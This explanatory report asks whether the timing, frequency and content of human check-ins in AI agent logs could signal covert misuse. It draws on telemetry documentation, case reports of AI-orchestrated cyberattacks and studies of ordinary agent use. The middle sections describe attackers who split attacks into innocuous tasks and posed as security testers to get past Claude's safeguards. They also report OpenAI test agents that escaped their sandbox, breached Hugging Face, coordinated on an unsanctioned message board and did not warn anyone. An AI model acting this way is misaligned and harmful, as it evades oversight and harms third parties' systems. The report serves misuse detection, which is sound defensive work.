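# Human approval patterns in AI agent logs as a signal of misuse

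## What is a human check-in, and what does an agent log record of it?

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by repeatedly using tools, for example to run commands or call web services. A person gives it an instruction, and it works for seconds or hours. A check-in is when the person steps in, as they do now and then, to approve or refuse an action, answer a question, change the agent's direction or stop the work. The software around the agent can record check-ins as telemetry, which is data a program collects about activity while it runs, such as times, action types and approval decisions.

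Human approval patterns are the regularities in those records: when people check in, how often, and what they say or approve. They might serve as a signal of misuse if people supervise an agent differently depending on what they are using it for. An authorised operation is work that the owner of the affected systems has permitted, including security testing. A covert campaign is a sustained operation carried out without permission against systems or people. Its operators present it as ordinary work to the provider, the company that runs the model and sees requests to it. A 2025 espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic designated GTG-1002 raised the question of whether check-ins could be used to tell the two apart. Nobody appears to have published a test of the idea.

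### A short coding session

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that work on a programmer's files and can run commands on their machine. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic divides the agent's loop into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, acting, and verifying the result. An agent told to "fix the failing tests" might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each step is a tool call, a single action the agent takes through a tool, and the agent uses the result of each call to help choose the next.

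Suppose a programmer gives that instruction in plan mode, where Claude Code explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. The agent reads for a minute, then stops and presents its plan, and the programmer approves it. This approval is a small example of an authorisation gate, a point where the operator has arranged for the agent to wait for a human decision before the next phase.

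Work continues in manual mode, where the agent needs permission to edit files and run shell commands. The agent's software shows a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to allow or refuse a specific action, in this case a file edit. The programmer chooses yes. The next prompt is for deleting one of the tests, and the programmer chooses no. The agent then finds two plausible readings of what the code should do and asks which is right, and the programmer types an answer. A little later, the programmer sees the agent working in the wrong folder, presses Escape to cancel the running tool call, and types a new instruction naming the right folder. The tests pass and the agent stops.

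That makes seven check-ins of six kinds, since the programmer gave an instruction twice. The plan approval, the approved prompt, the refusal and the answer each came after the agent had stopped, so the time between the stop and the response is the programmer's reaction delay. The programmer interrupted and gave the instructions unprompted, and the timing of those check-ins depends on whether anyone was watching.

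Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A session is a linked series of turns in one product. A programmer can check in without ending a turn by typing a correction while tools are running, which the agent reads once those calls finish before carrying on. When the agent stops on its own, it is usually for reasons other than permission. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic attributed 35% of these stops to offering a choice between approaches, 12% to requesting missing credentials or access, and 11% to seeking approval or confirmation before acting.

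The number of check-ins in a job depends heavily on the settings. Experienced users often choose auto-approve, which lets actions run without a person answering a prompt. When Anthropic gathered the data for its study, Claude Code by default required users to approve each action. Recent versions instead start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. In auto mode, the session above would probably contain neither the yes nor the no. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software prompts the user only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total.

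Codex requires approval for a different set of actions. In the standard preset described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read, edit and run commands freely inside the working folder, but needs approval to edit files outside it or run commands that use the network. Users can turn the prompts off or send eligible ones to a reviewing agent. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found run-time approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems. The same programmer doing the same job could leave seven check-ins under one configuration and a single instruction under another, so a raw count depends as much on the software as on the person.

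### What the log keeps

When the programmer allowed the edit, Claude Code could have written a `tool_decision` event. According to Anthropic's telemetry reference, this event records the time, a sequence number, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the decision (accept or reject) and the source of the decision. Logs from Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, include the same decision and source fields. Agent logs record other check-ins differently, and some hardly at all.

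| Check-in | Who starts it | Trace in Claude Code's exported telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Person | `user_prompt` event with the time and the length of the text |
| Plan approval | Agent | Probably a `permission_mode_changed` event, with leaving plan mode as the trigger |
| Approved prompt | Agent | `tool_decision`: accept, source `user_temporary` or `user_permanent` |
| Refusal | Agent | `tool_decision`: reject, source `user_reject` |
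| Answer to a question | Agent | No event of its own; the agent asks through a tool, so the answer probably appears as a tool result |
| Interruption | Person | No event of its own; dismissing a pending prompt gives `user_abort` |

The source field matters most for approval patterns because it partly separates people's decisions from automatic ones. `user_temporary` marks an approval for one action or, in some cases, for the rest of the session, and `user_permanent` marks an approval with a request not to ask again. `hook` marks a decision by a script attached to the agent. `config` covers every other automatic decision, whether it came from project settings, company policy, the active permission mode, a tool being inherently safe, or permission that a person gave earlier in the session. Anthropic notes that the event does not indicate which of these applied, so an analyst who sees forty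 `config` approvals cannot tell whether a person had given permission for any of them.

Counting the `user` values can also misstate how many decisions people made. In an interactive session, `user_permanent` appears once, when the person makes the choice, and later calls under the same rule appear as `config`. In sessions that another program runs, the original choice and every later match appear as `user_permanent`, so one decision can be counted fifty times. Counting `user_prompt` events overstates human input, because Claude Code logs one on turns that it starts by itself. The meanings of the values change between versions. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged a permission request that failed for technical reasons as a user's refusal, and it now logs it as `config`. A log that spans the change would show fewer refusals even if people behaved the same way.

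Codex keeps a similar record but divides it differently. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the `codex.tool_decision` event records the outcome (approved or denied) and whether it came from the configuration or the user. A separate counter sorts approval requests into five outcomes: approved, approved with an amendment, approved for the session, denied and aborted. In March 2026, a code change described in *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) gave the reviewing agent's decisions their own label, `automated_reviewer`. This separation is useful, whereas Claude Code's `config` appears to mix the equivalent decisions with plain rules.

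The duration of a check-in is harder to get than its time of day. Claude Code can measure how long a tool call waited for a permission decision, but only through a tracing feature that is still in beta and off by default. It also counts active time, separating the user's typing and reading from the agent's processing. This is the closest measure in the logs to the human time share, the share of a session's elapsed time in which a person is reviewing or instructing. None of these fields shows what the person was doing during a wait, so ten minutes before an approval could have been spent reading carefully or taking a coffee break.

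By default, both products record only the length of an instruction and redact its text. Neither exports these logs unless someone turns export on.

### Who sees which part

How much a provider can see depends on how the customer reaches the model. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, Anthropic can link requests across sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish. Many customers instead build their own agents and send requests through the API, an interface that lets one program call another. Anthropic reports "no reliable way" to group these requests into sessions. Its study therefore analysed each API tool call separately, with its accompanying context, and could not reconstruct what an agent did over hours.

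Estimates of human involvement based on a single call can be too high or too low. Anthropic had its model Claude read each call's context and estimate whether a person was taking part. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no one, but it sometimes wrongly concluded that a person was involved, for instance because the agent was moderating a user's message. Conversely, when an agent looks autonomous from the API, a person may still review its work later in the customer's own systems, where the provider cannot observe it.

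A click on "yes" is even harder for the provider to detect. The person clicks on the customer's side, and the next request to the model includes the tool call's result whether a person or a setting allowed the call. The provider would see only a gap between two requests, which includes the tool's running time and any human delay. This is an inference from how the loop works, and no provider has published an account of its internal logs that would confirm or refute it. A provider can collect more from its own software. By default, Codex sends OpenAI anonymous usage metrics, including the counter of approval outcomes. OpenAI could use these metrics to see how users as a whole answer prompts, but not to identify a suspicious account, because they contain no personal identifiers.

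Even in a provider's own product, a session is a unit of record-keeping. In Claude Code, clearing the conversation or branching off a copy of it starts a new session identifier, while resuming an old session keeps the old one. A campaign may spread over many sessions, and a detector that scores each one separately would capture only parts of the campaign's pattern of human check-ins.

An employer that turns on the export gets the fullest picture of its own staff. When people sign in with a Claude account, Anthropic attaches an email address and account identifiers to every event, which links each approval or refusal to a named person. When they use a bare API key or a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, the only identifiers are for the installation and the session, unless the employer adds more. OpenAI (2026) describes using such logs in its internal deployment of Codex. Ordinary security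 monitoring shows that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a network connection, and the agent's log adds the original request and the approval decisions. After an alert, an AI system reads the agent's log to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation. The approvals thus help to explain an alert that something else has raised. Claude Code emits only the raw events and leaves customers to detect anomalies with their own tools.

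Little of this telemetry is available in the cases that matter most. People who run a covert campaign from their own machines have no employer collecting it, and they can leave the export off. An employer's log helps when the offender is an insider or an intruder using a staff member's account. Otherwise, the provider is the only outside party that can see any of the check-ins.

The victim sees only network activity, such as connections, attempted logins and outgoing data. From that activity, the victim can't tell whether a pause means that an operator was reading the agent's findings before approving the next phase, that the model was slow, or that the attack had moved to another target.

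### Timing, frequency and content

The timing, frequency and content of check-ins could each help signal misuse. Timing is when a check-in happens, both by the clock and relative to what the agent has just done, and includes how long the agent waited for an answer. Frequency is the number of check-ins per turn, per tool call or per hour. Content is what the person writes, approves or refuses. If the session above lasted twenty minutes and the programmer spent four of them reading and typing, the frequency was 21 check-ins an hour and the human time share was 20%.

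Logs capture some of these features better than others. The default redaction leaves time stamps in place. Frequency can be measured if the log distinguishes people's decisions from those made automatically by settings. Exported logs omit the text of instructions unless someone has asked for it, though the provider receives that text in the requests. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, so an approval alone tells an observer little. What the user approved is likely to be more informative.

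Judging any such signal takes some vocabulary from statistics. The base rate is the share of all sessions or accounts that are in fact malicious. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions or accounts that a detector wrongly flags. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observed pattern is under misuse than under legitimate use:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{misuse})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{legitimate use})}$$

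In a hypothetical example, a long unattended run followed by a one-word approval occurs in 30% of covert campaigns and 10% of legitimate sessions. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so seeing the pattern triples the odds of misuse implied by the base rate.

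## What did human check-ins look like in known malicious campaigns?

Getting real percentages for such a calculation would require check-in records from many covert campaigns, and no provider appears to have published any. The public evidence consists of case reports, mostly Anthropic's, that describe who decided what and occasionally how long the decision took. GTG-1002 is the most useful case because Anthropic gave times for both the operators and the agent.

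### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation's extent and banning accounts as it identified them. The group behind it targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The initial targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

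The operators built a framework around Claude Code so that they did not have to type each step themselves. It split an attack into small technical tasks, passed each task to an instance of Claude, tracked progress and moved the campaign from one phase to the next. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing, so their instructions resembled those of an authorised operation.

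A person began each campaign by entering a target. The agent then worked alone until it reached an authorisation gate, where it presented written findings and waited for a decision. In its shorter public announcement of the case, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report gives no count, but it describes four kinds of decision, which would fit the estimate if some came up more than once.

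| Point in the campaign | What the operator decided | Agent's working time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Which organisation to attack | Not given | Not given |
| Before exploitation | Whether to attack the weaknesses that the agent had found | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Before moving further into the network | Whether to use stolen credentials, and whether to enter particularly sensitive systems | Not given | Not given |
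| Before finishing with the data | What to extract and what to keep | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Both pairs of times come from examples that Anthropic described task by task. In the first, the agent found a weakness, confirmed that an attack on it would work and wrote a report. The operator read the findings and recommendations and approved the attack, and the agent then broke in and explored the internal network. The one to four hours cover the agent's work before and after the approval.

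In the second example, the operator checked in only at the end, after the agent had sorted the data in a database by its value to the group and written a summary. The agent seems to have downloaded the data before this review. If so, the theft had already happened, and the operator's approval only settled which data the group would keep.

As a rough estimate from these figures, the human share of elapsed time was about 1% to 14%, taking elapsed time as the agent's time plus the operator's. In the first example, the share ranges from 0.8% (2/242), for two minutes of review and four hours of agent work, to 14% (10/70), for ten minutes of review and one hour of agent work. In the second, it ranges from 1.4% (5/365) to 14% (20/140).

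That range is wide mostly because it pairs the shortest reviews with the longest runs, and the longest reviews with the shortest runs. If longer runs took longer to review because they produced more to read, the share was between 3% and 5% in both examples. That is well below the 20% in the hypothetical coding session described earlier, but it is based on two examples from one group, and Anthropic does not explain how it measured the operators' time.

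The calculation also leaves out any delay between the end of a run and the operator's review. Suppose the agent finished a four-hour run at midnight and the operator spent ten minutes on the findings at eight the next morning. The operator's share of elapsed time would drop from 4% to 1.4%, although the work was the same. Anthropic separately estimates that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. This figure measures work rather than elapsed time, and it may include tasks outside the two examples, such as choosing targets and persuading Claude to take part.

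With a share of 3% to 5%, one operator could also, in principle, rotate between 20 or 30 such runs without keeping any of them waiting for long. The group did attack several targets at once, with Claude keeping a separate context for each. An operator could therefore have been busy all day while each session looked nearly unattended. The check-ins in a single campaign might also have come from several people, since the agent kept detailed notes that let one operator take over from another, and campaigns resumed across sessions over several days.

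Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to validate everything Claude claimed, and describes this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators probably spent some of their minutes at the approval gates on this quality control, which careful programmers also do. Attackers will need to do less of it as models become more reliable.

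Press coverage sometimes left out the human approvals. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) called the case the first documented "fully automated cyberattack". Anthropic claimed only that the attack ran largely without human intervention. The difference matters here because a fully automated attack would have left no approvals to study.

### What Anthropic used timing for

Anthropic analysed the tempo, request volume and activity patterns in GTG-1002 to estimate how much of the work the AI had done, and concluded that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests and sustained several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which Anthropic treated as further evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information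 rather than writing explanations for someone to read.

The campaign's speed is good evidence that an agent was working without close supervision. It is much weaker evidence of malice, since an authorised security test run through a similar framework could be just as fast. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with the speed of legitimate customers' activity.

As far as the published account shows, the gaps between approvals did not expose the group either. Anthropic attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack" but does not specify whether the volume of requests, the repetition of suspicious tasks or something else led to it. After the case, the company improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks, but it mentions no measure based on human check-ins.

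It is also unclear how an approval in this campaign appeared in Anthropic's records. The group's own framework managed the transitions between phases, so the operator may have approved an attack in the framework, which then sent Claude its next instructions. In that case, Anthropic's records would show an ordinary new request, possibly with no sign that a person had just spent ten minutes reading. Claude Code's built-in permission prompts might not have been used.

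### The "vibe hacking" case

Anthropic contrasted GTG-1002 with an extortion operation it had described a few months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A cybercriminal, whom Anthropic tracked as GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and typically demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and an AI model writes it.

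In its later account of GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that humans in the extortion case had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Humans were involved much less often in GTG-1002, even though the attack was larger. On this description, the extortionist's sessions would have contained steady human input, whereas GTG-1002's operators left long gaps and returned at the approval gates.

Anthropic's original account, from August 2025, is less clear-cut. The criminal kept a standing instruction file that Claude Code consulted whenever it responded. The file set out preferred methods, rules for prioritising victims and a cover story about authorised security testing. Within those preferences, Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how best to enter networks, which data to take and, after analysing victims' finances, how much ransom to demand. A person directed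 the operation but delegated some decisions that GTG-1002's operators kept for themselves, such as what data to take.

Anthropic's report includes a simulated summary of one of these sessions, with the details replaced by descriptions. According to the summary, the criminal had disabled confirmations and wanted Claude to act without hesitation and move to the next victim after finishing with one. If that reflects the real sessions, the log would have contained few human approvals, even though the criminal gave Claude a lot of direction. That direction would have appeared in typed instructions and in a file written in advance. Counting approvals would then have made this operation look less supervised than GTG-1002, although Anthropic ranks this one as more supervised. Anthropic did not report the number of instructions or any durations, so the human share of the time cannot be calculated.

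### The range in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In some operations, people still used Claude conversationally, as an assistant for writing malware or building surveillance tools. In others, groups of agents worked for hours or days with minimal human input. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse. They show what is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is.

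GTG-20006 was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A person made each targeting decision, and Claude then ran commands and collected data under that person's direction. Other parts of the operation ran unattended. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt and revised it until the product no longer detected it.

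In the phishing part of the operation, people stepped in mainly to revise the "skills", reusable instructions that told the agents how to carry out each job. Unlike the gates in GTG-1002, these check-ins happened when a workflow needed improvement, whichever phase the attack had reached, and they changed how later jobs would run instead of approving one action. On timing alone, they would probably resemble a developer maintaining an automated process. One account could have contained close supervision, occasional maintenance and fully unattended work, so an average across the three would describe none of them well.

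GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals that it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. The operators typically gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets. The agent then examined each system, wrote and ran its own scripts, summarised the results and repeated the process until it had finished. The operators often did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the specifics to the agent. Anthropic also compares this to vibe hacking, but the term here describes far less human direction than it did in the 2025 contrast, so it is a poor guide to how often a person checked in.

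The speed of these intrusions limits how many check-ins they could contain. In one, the attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At the rate in GTG-1002's first example, one review for every one to four hours of agent work, the log would have shown at most three reviews and possibly none. Another affiliate collected access credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. The same rate would have produced between 8 and 34 reviews. Anthropic does not report how many reviews there were. Some affiliates also worked through AI accounts stolen from their victims, which would have mixed their activity with a legitimate customer's.

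GTG-50020, a financially motivated Russian-speaking actor, ran agents in two ways side by side. In one, the operator wrote a file defining the scope for each target and launched agents to work within it. In the other, agents tested and attacked web applications without human supervision. The actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Since the same actor worked both ways, the amount of supervision seems to have depended at least as much on the job as on the person.

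The clearest example of scheduled work comes from GTG-10007, an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, who probably lived in Changsha. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and its research into software vulnerabilities continued even while the members were away. It also ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule, without human involvement. The agents downloaded publicly accessible material, such as military contract postings and official publications, and a connected process summarised and scored it for people to read later.

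GTG-10007's operators spent most of their time developing automated workflows and reading the output. They worked directly on intrusions once a workflow, or weak or stolen credentials, had given them access to a system. The sessions with the most human input may therefore have been those in which the group already had access. The workflows targeted organisations around the world, but the operators did hands-on work only on victims in China. The thirteen collection agents, which gathered publicly available material, ran without supervision.

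That mismatch fits a caveat in Anthropic's 2026 account, which treats autonomy and harm as separate. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but severity depends on many other things, and a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. Anthropic does not identify those compromises or describe their check-in patterns. Still, the caveat weakens any rule that treats long unattended runs as the mark of a dangerous user. Such a rule might flag GTG-10007's collection of public documents but miss someone personally guiding the theft of private ones.

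Anthropic also found that people had kept the decisions that mattered most to them, remaining heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. This resembles GTG-1002, where the operators entered the target at the start and chose what data to keep at the end. People made similar kinds of decisions in each group, but the number and spacing of those decisions varied. Some of them would have left no trace with the provider, since a criminal can choose a victim or negotiate a ransom without opening an agent session.

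Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a similar division of labour in a case from outside Anthropic. A Chinese-speaking attacker used Telegram to instruct an agent that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent found targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed impact came from attacks that the person carried out manually, so the most harmful work may not have passed through the agent at all. The Telegram messages were effectively check-ins, but a record of them would have been in Telegram and the agent's own software.

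### Attacks with no human at any stage

According to CyberInsider, as of September 2026 Google had not yet observed attackers running autonomous operations from end to end. Google announced the first such case on 16 November in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from the company's Threat Intelligence Group. The attackers spoke Russian, but Google did not link them to a named group or state. Their system, which Google called exploit_agent, watched for security fixes in widely used software, worked out what each fix had repaired and attacked computers that had not yet installed it. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion.

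People made decisions before the system started. They built it and had to supply the keys that gave it access to AI models, and a comment in its configuration file showed where to put them. The stolen data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, so someone may have chosen those sectors, although the accounts of the case do not establish when or how. Once running, exploit_agent could find and attack targets without approval. Compared with GTG-1002, the operators had moved their decisions to the start and removed the later approval gates.

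The evidence has limits. Google's researchers found the system on an exposed server, together with stolen data and tools for working inside victims' networks. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. A server's contents can show that software was able to run without a person, but on their own they are weaker evidence that nobody ever checked on it. The sentence Otto quotes from Google refers specifically to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which leaves some doubt about whether the later stages also ran without a person.

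A commercial model provider would have found exploit_agent hard to follow even if its operators had checked in. The system combined leading commercial models with models that ran on the attackers' own machines, so the provider would have seen only some of the steps. The absence of a human from those steps would also have been weak evidence of misuse, since legitimate automated services send requests all day without anyone approving them.

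The other widely reported case had no human attacker. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as the work of an autonomous AI agent system from end to end. The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI explained in its technical report that it had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it used only for internal research. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the models from the internet, and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

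The agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. OpenAI had not intended this, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, stated in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) that no human had directed the attack. The incident was not a covert campaign, because OpenAI was running the agents itself for a purpose it had authorised.

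The Hugging Face intrusion involved far more actions than a person could have reviewed one by one. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the incident from the agents' logs. An extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour. A supervisor who checked in every four hours, at the slow end of GTG-1002's first example, would have found around 650 new actions each time.

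Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. Roughly 700 of the agents' transcripts contain evidence of participation in the attack, according to the explainer *The Hugging Face Incident*.

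The explainer also quotes three instances in which agents considered starting a check-in themselves, by warning humans about what they were seeing. METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

The incident is a difficult case for approval patterns because the same run included both authorised and unauthorised work. Automated tests of this kind normally proceed without a person approving each action. If this one did too, there would have been no check-ins on record either before or after the agents left the sandbox. The change would have shown in the agents' actions and their messages to one another. OpenAI concluded that the system-level safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, and it plans to monitor its internal agents' written reasoning more closely.

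## How do legitimate users check in on long-running agents?

Most legitimate work with agents, unlike OpenAI's unattended test, happens in short bursts, and a person reads each result before typing the next instruction. But a small minority of turns run much longer, and software now answers many of the permission prompts that people used to come back to answer.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

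Anthropic's February 2026 study has the broadest figures on ordinary use, covering millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, Anthropic timed turns and counted interruptions across all interactive use. For the API, it took a random sample of about a million tool calls and had Claude rate each call for task complexity and human involvement. Anthropic did not report malicious accounts separately, so the figures describe users in general, nearly all of whom were presumably doing legitimate work.

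The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed stable, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that better models were only part of the cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious tasks.

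From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled within weeks and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, the normal range of legitimate behaviour shifted for reasons unrelated to misuse, and a detector with fixed thresholds would have needed adjusting.

Supervision also changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. These changes are compatible because users who don't approve each action beforehand can still step in while the agent works. For example, if the agent is about to edit files in the wrong folder, a new user sees this in a permission prompt and refuses. An experienced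 user on auto-approve gets no prompt but notices the edits as they happen and presses Escape, so the log shows an interruption instead of a refusal.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. Other factors may have contributed to this pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and Claude Code's default at the time pushed newcomers towards approving every action. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

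Interruptions aren't always a sign of careful oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled over the same months, so the decline in interventions was not a sign of neglect, at least in this group.

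The API data show a similar pattern. A person appeared to take part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

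The study also covers only one provider, and its session data come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

### Later figures

Outside researchers have since measured some of the same behaviour. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The September release contains more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The paper's analysis of turns covers only Claude Code, to allow comparison with Anthropic's study.

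| Measure | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 4.5% |

In both sources, most turns are very short and a few last about an hour. The sources differ on who starts check-ins more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while in *SWE-chat* the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The difference could come from the users, the software versions or the definitions. It affects what a log can show, because a reaction delay exists only when the agent has stopped and is waiting.

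Users also oversee agents by responding to their work. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back on what the agent had done after about 46% of prompts, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. They usually did this in an ordinary new message after the agent had finished. A count of approvals and interruptions would miss nearly all of this pushback, since a correction and a fresh task both appear in the log as a new instruction. However, the sample is unusual because these developers were early adopters willing to make their sessions public, and an AI model classified the pushback.

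Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and occasionally more than 100. The number depended on how well the person understood the task, with about five actions per prompt in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. Experts therefore gave less than half as many instructions for the same amount of agent activity. This gap appeared within every kind of work Anthropic examined.

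People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, the number of actions per turn rose to about 16. A log with few instructions could therefore come from an expert who gives precise ones or from a user who has handed over the planning, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Approval fatigue

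Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, a figure Anthropic gives while discussing approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as prompts multiply. There are at least two possible explanations for the high rate. Most of the agent's proposed actions may be fine, or people may have stopped reading the prompts. Wang and colleagues report that a single request to restructure part of a program can trigger dozens of prompts.

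Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

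The same people said they paid more attention when the stakes were higher. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may have overstated how careful they are. They still suggest that a two-second approval means something different for reading a file than for deleting one.

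*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that directly measured the decisions of 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

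The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the excessive ones. Their overall acceptance rate was about 73%, well below the 93% for Claude Code. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Yan's agent overstepped far more often than a coding agent normally would and the participants saw only 18 prompts. They do illustrate how much an acceptance rate depends on what the agent asks for. It would therefore be risky to read 93% as a measure of carelessness, or to treat a user who accepts 99% as suspicious.

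Yan's figures also give a rough idea of how long an honest decision takes. Participants who answered all 18 prompts took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per prompt. When a model handled the routine actions and left participants only ten prompts, they spent about 12 seconds on each, possibly because these prompts included all seven excessive actions and were harder. The actions were simulated and had no real consequences, and reviewing a long technical report would take far longer.

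Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users approved everything automatically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Their logs would contain almost no approvals, even though these users weren't trying to hide anything.

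### Software that decides in the user's place

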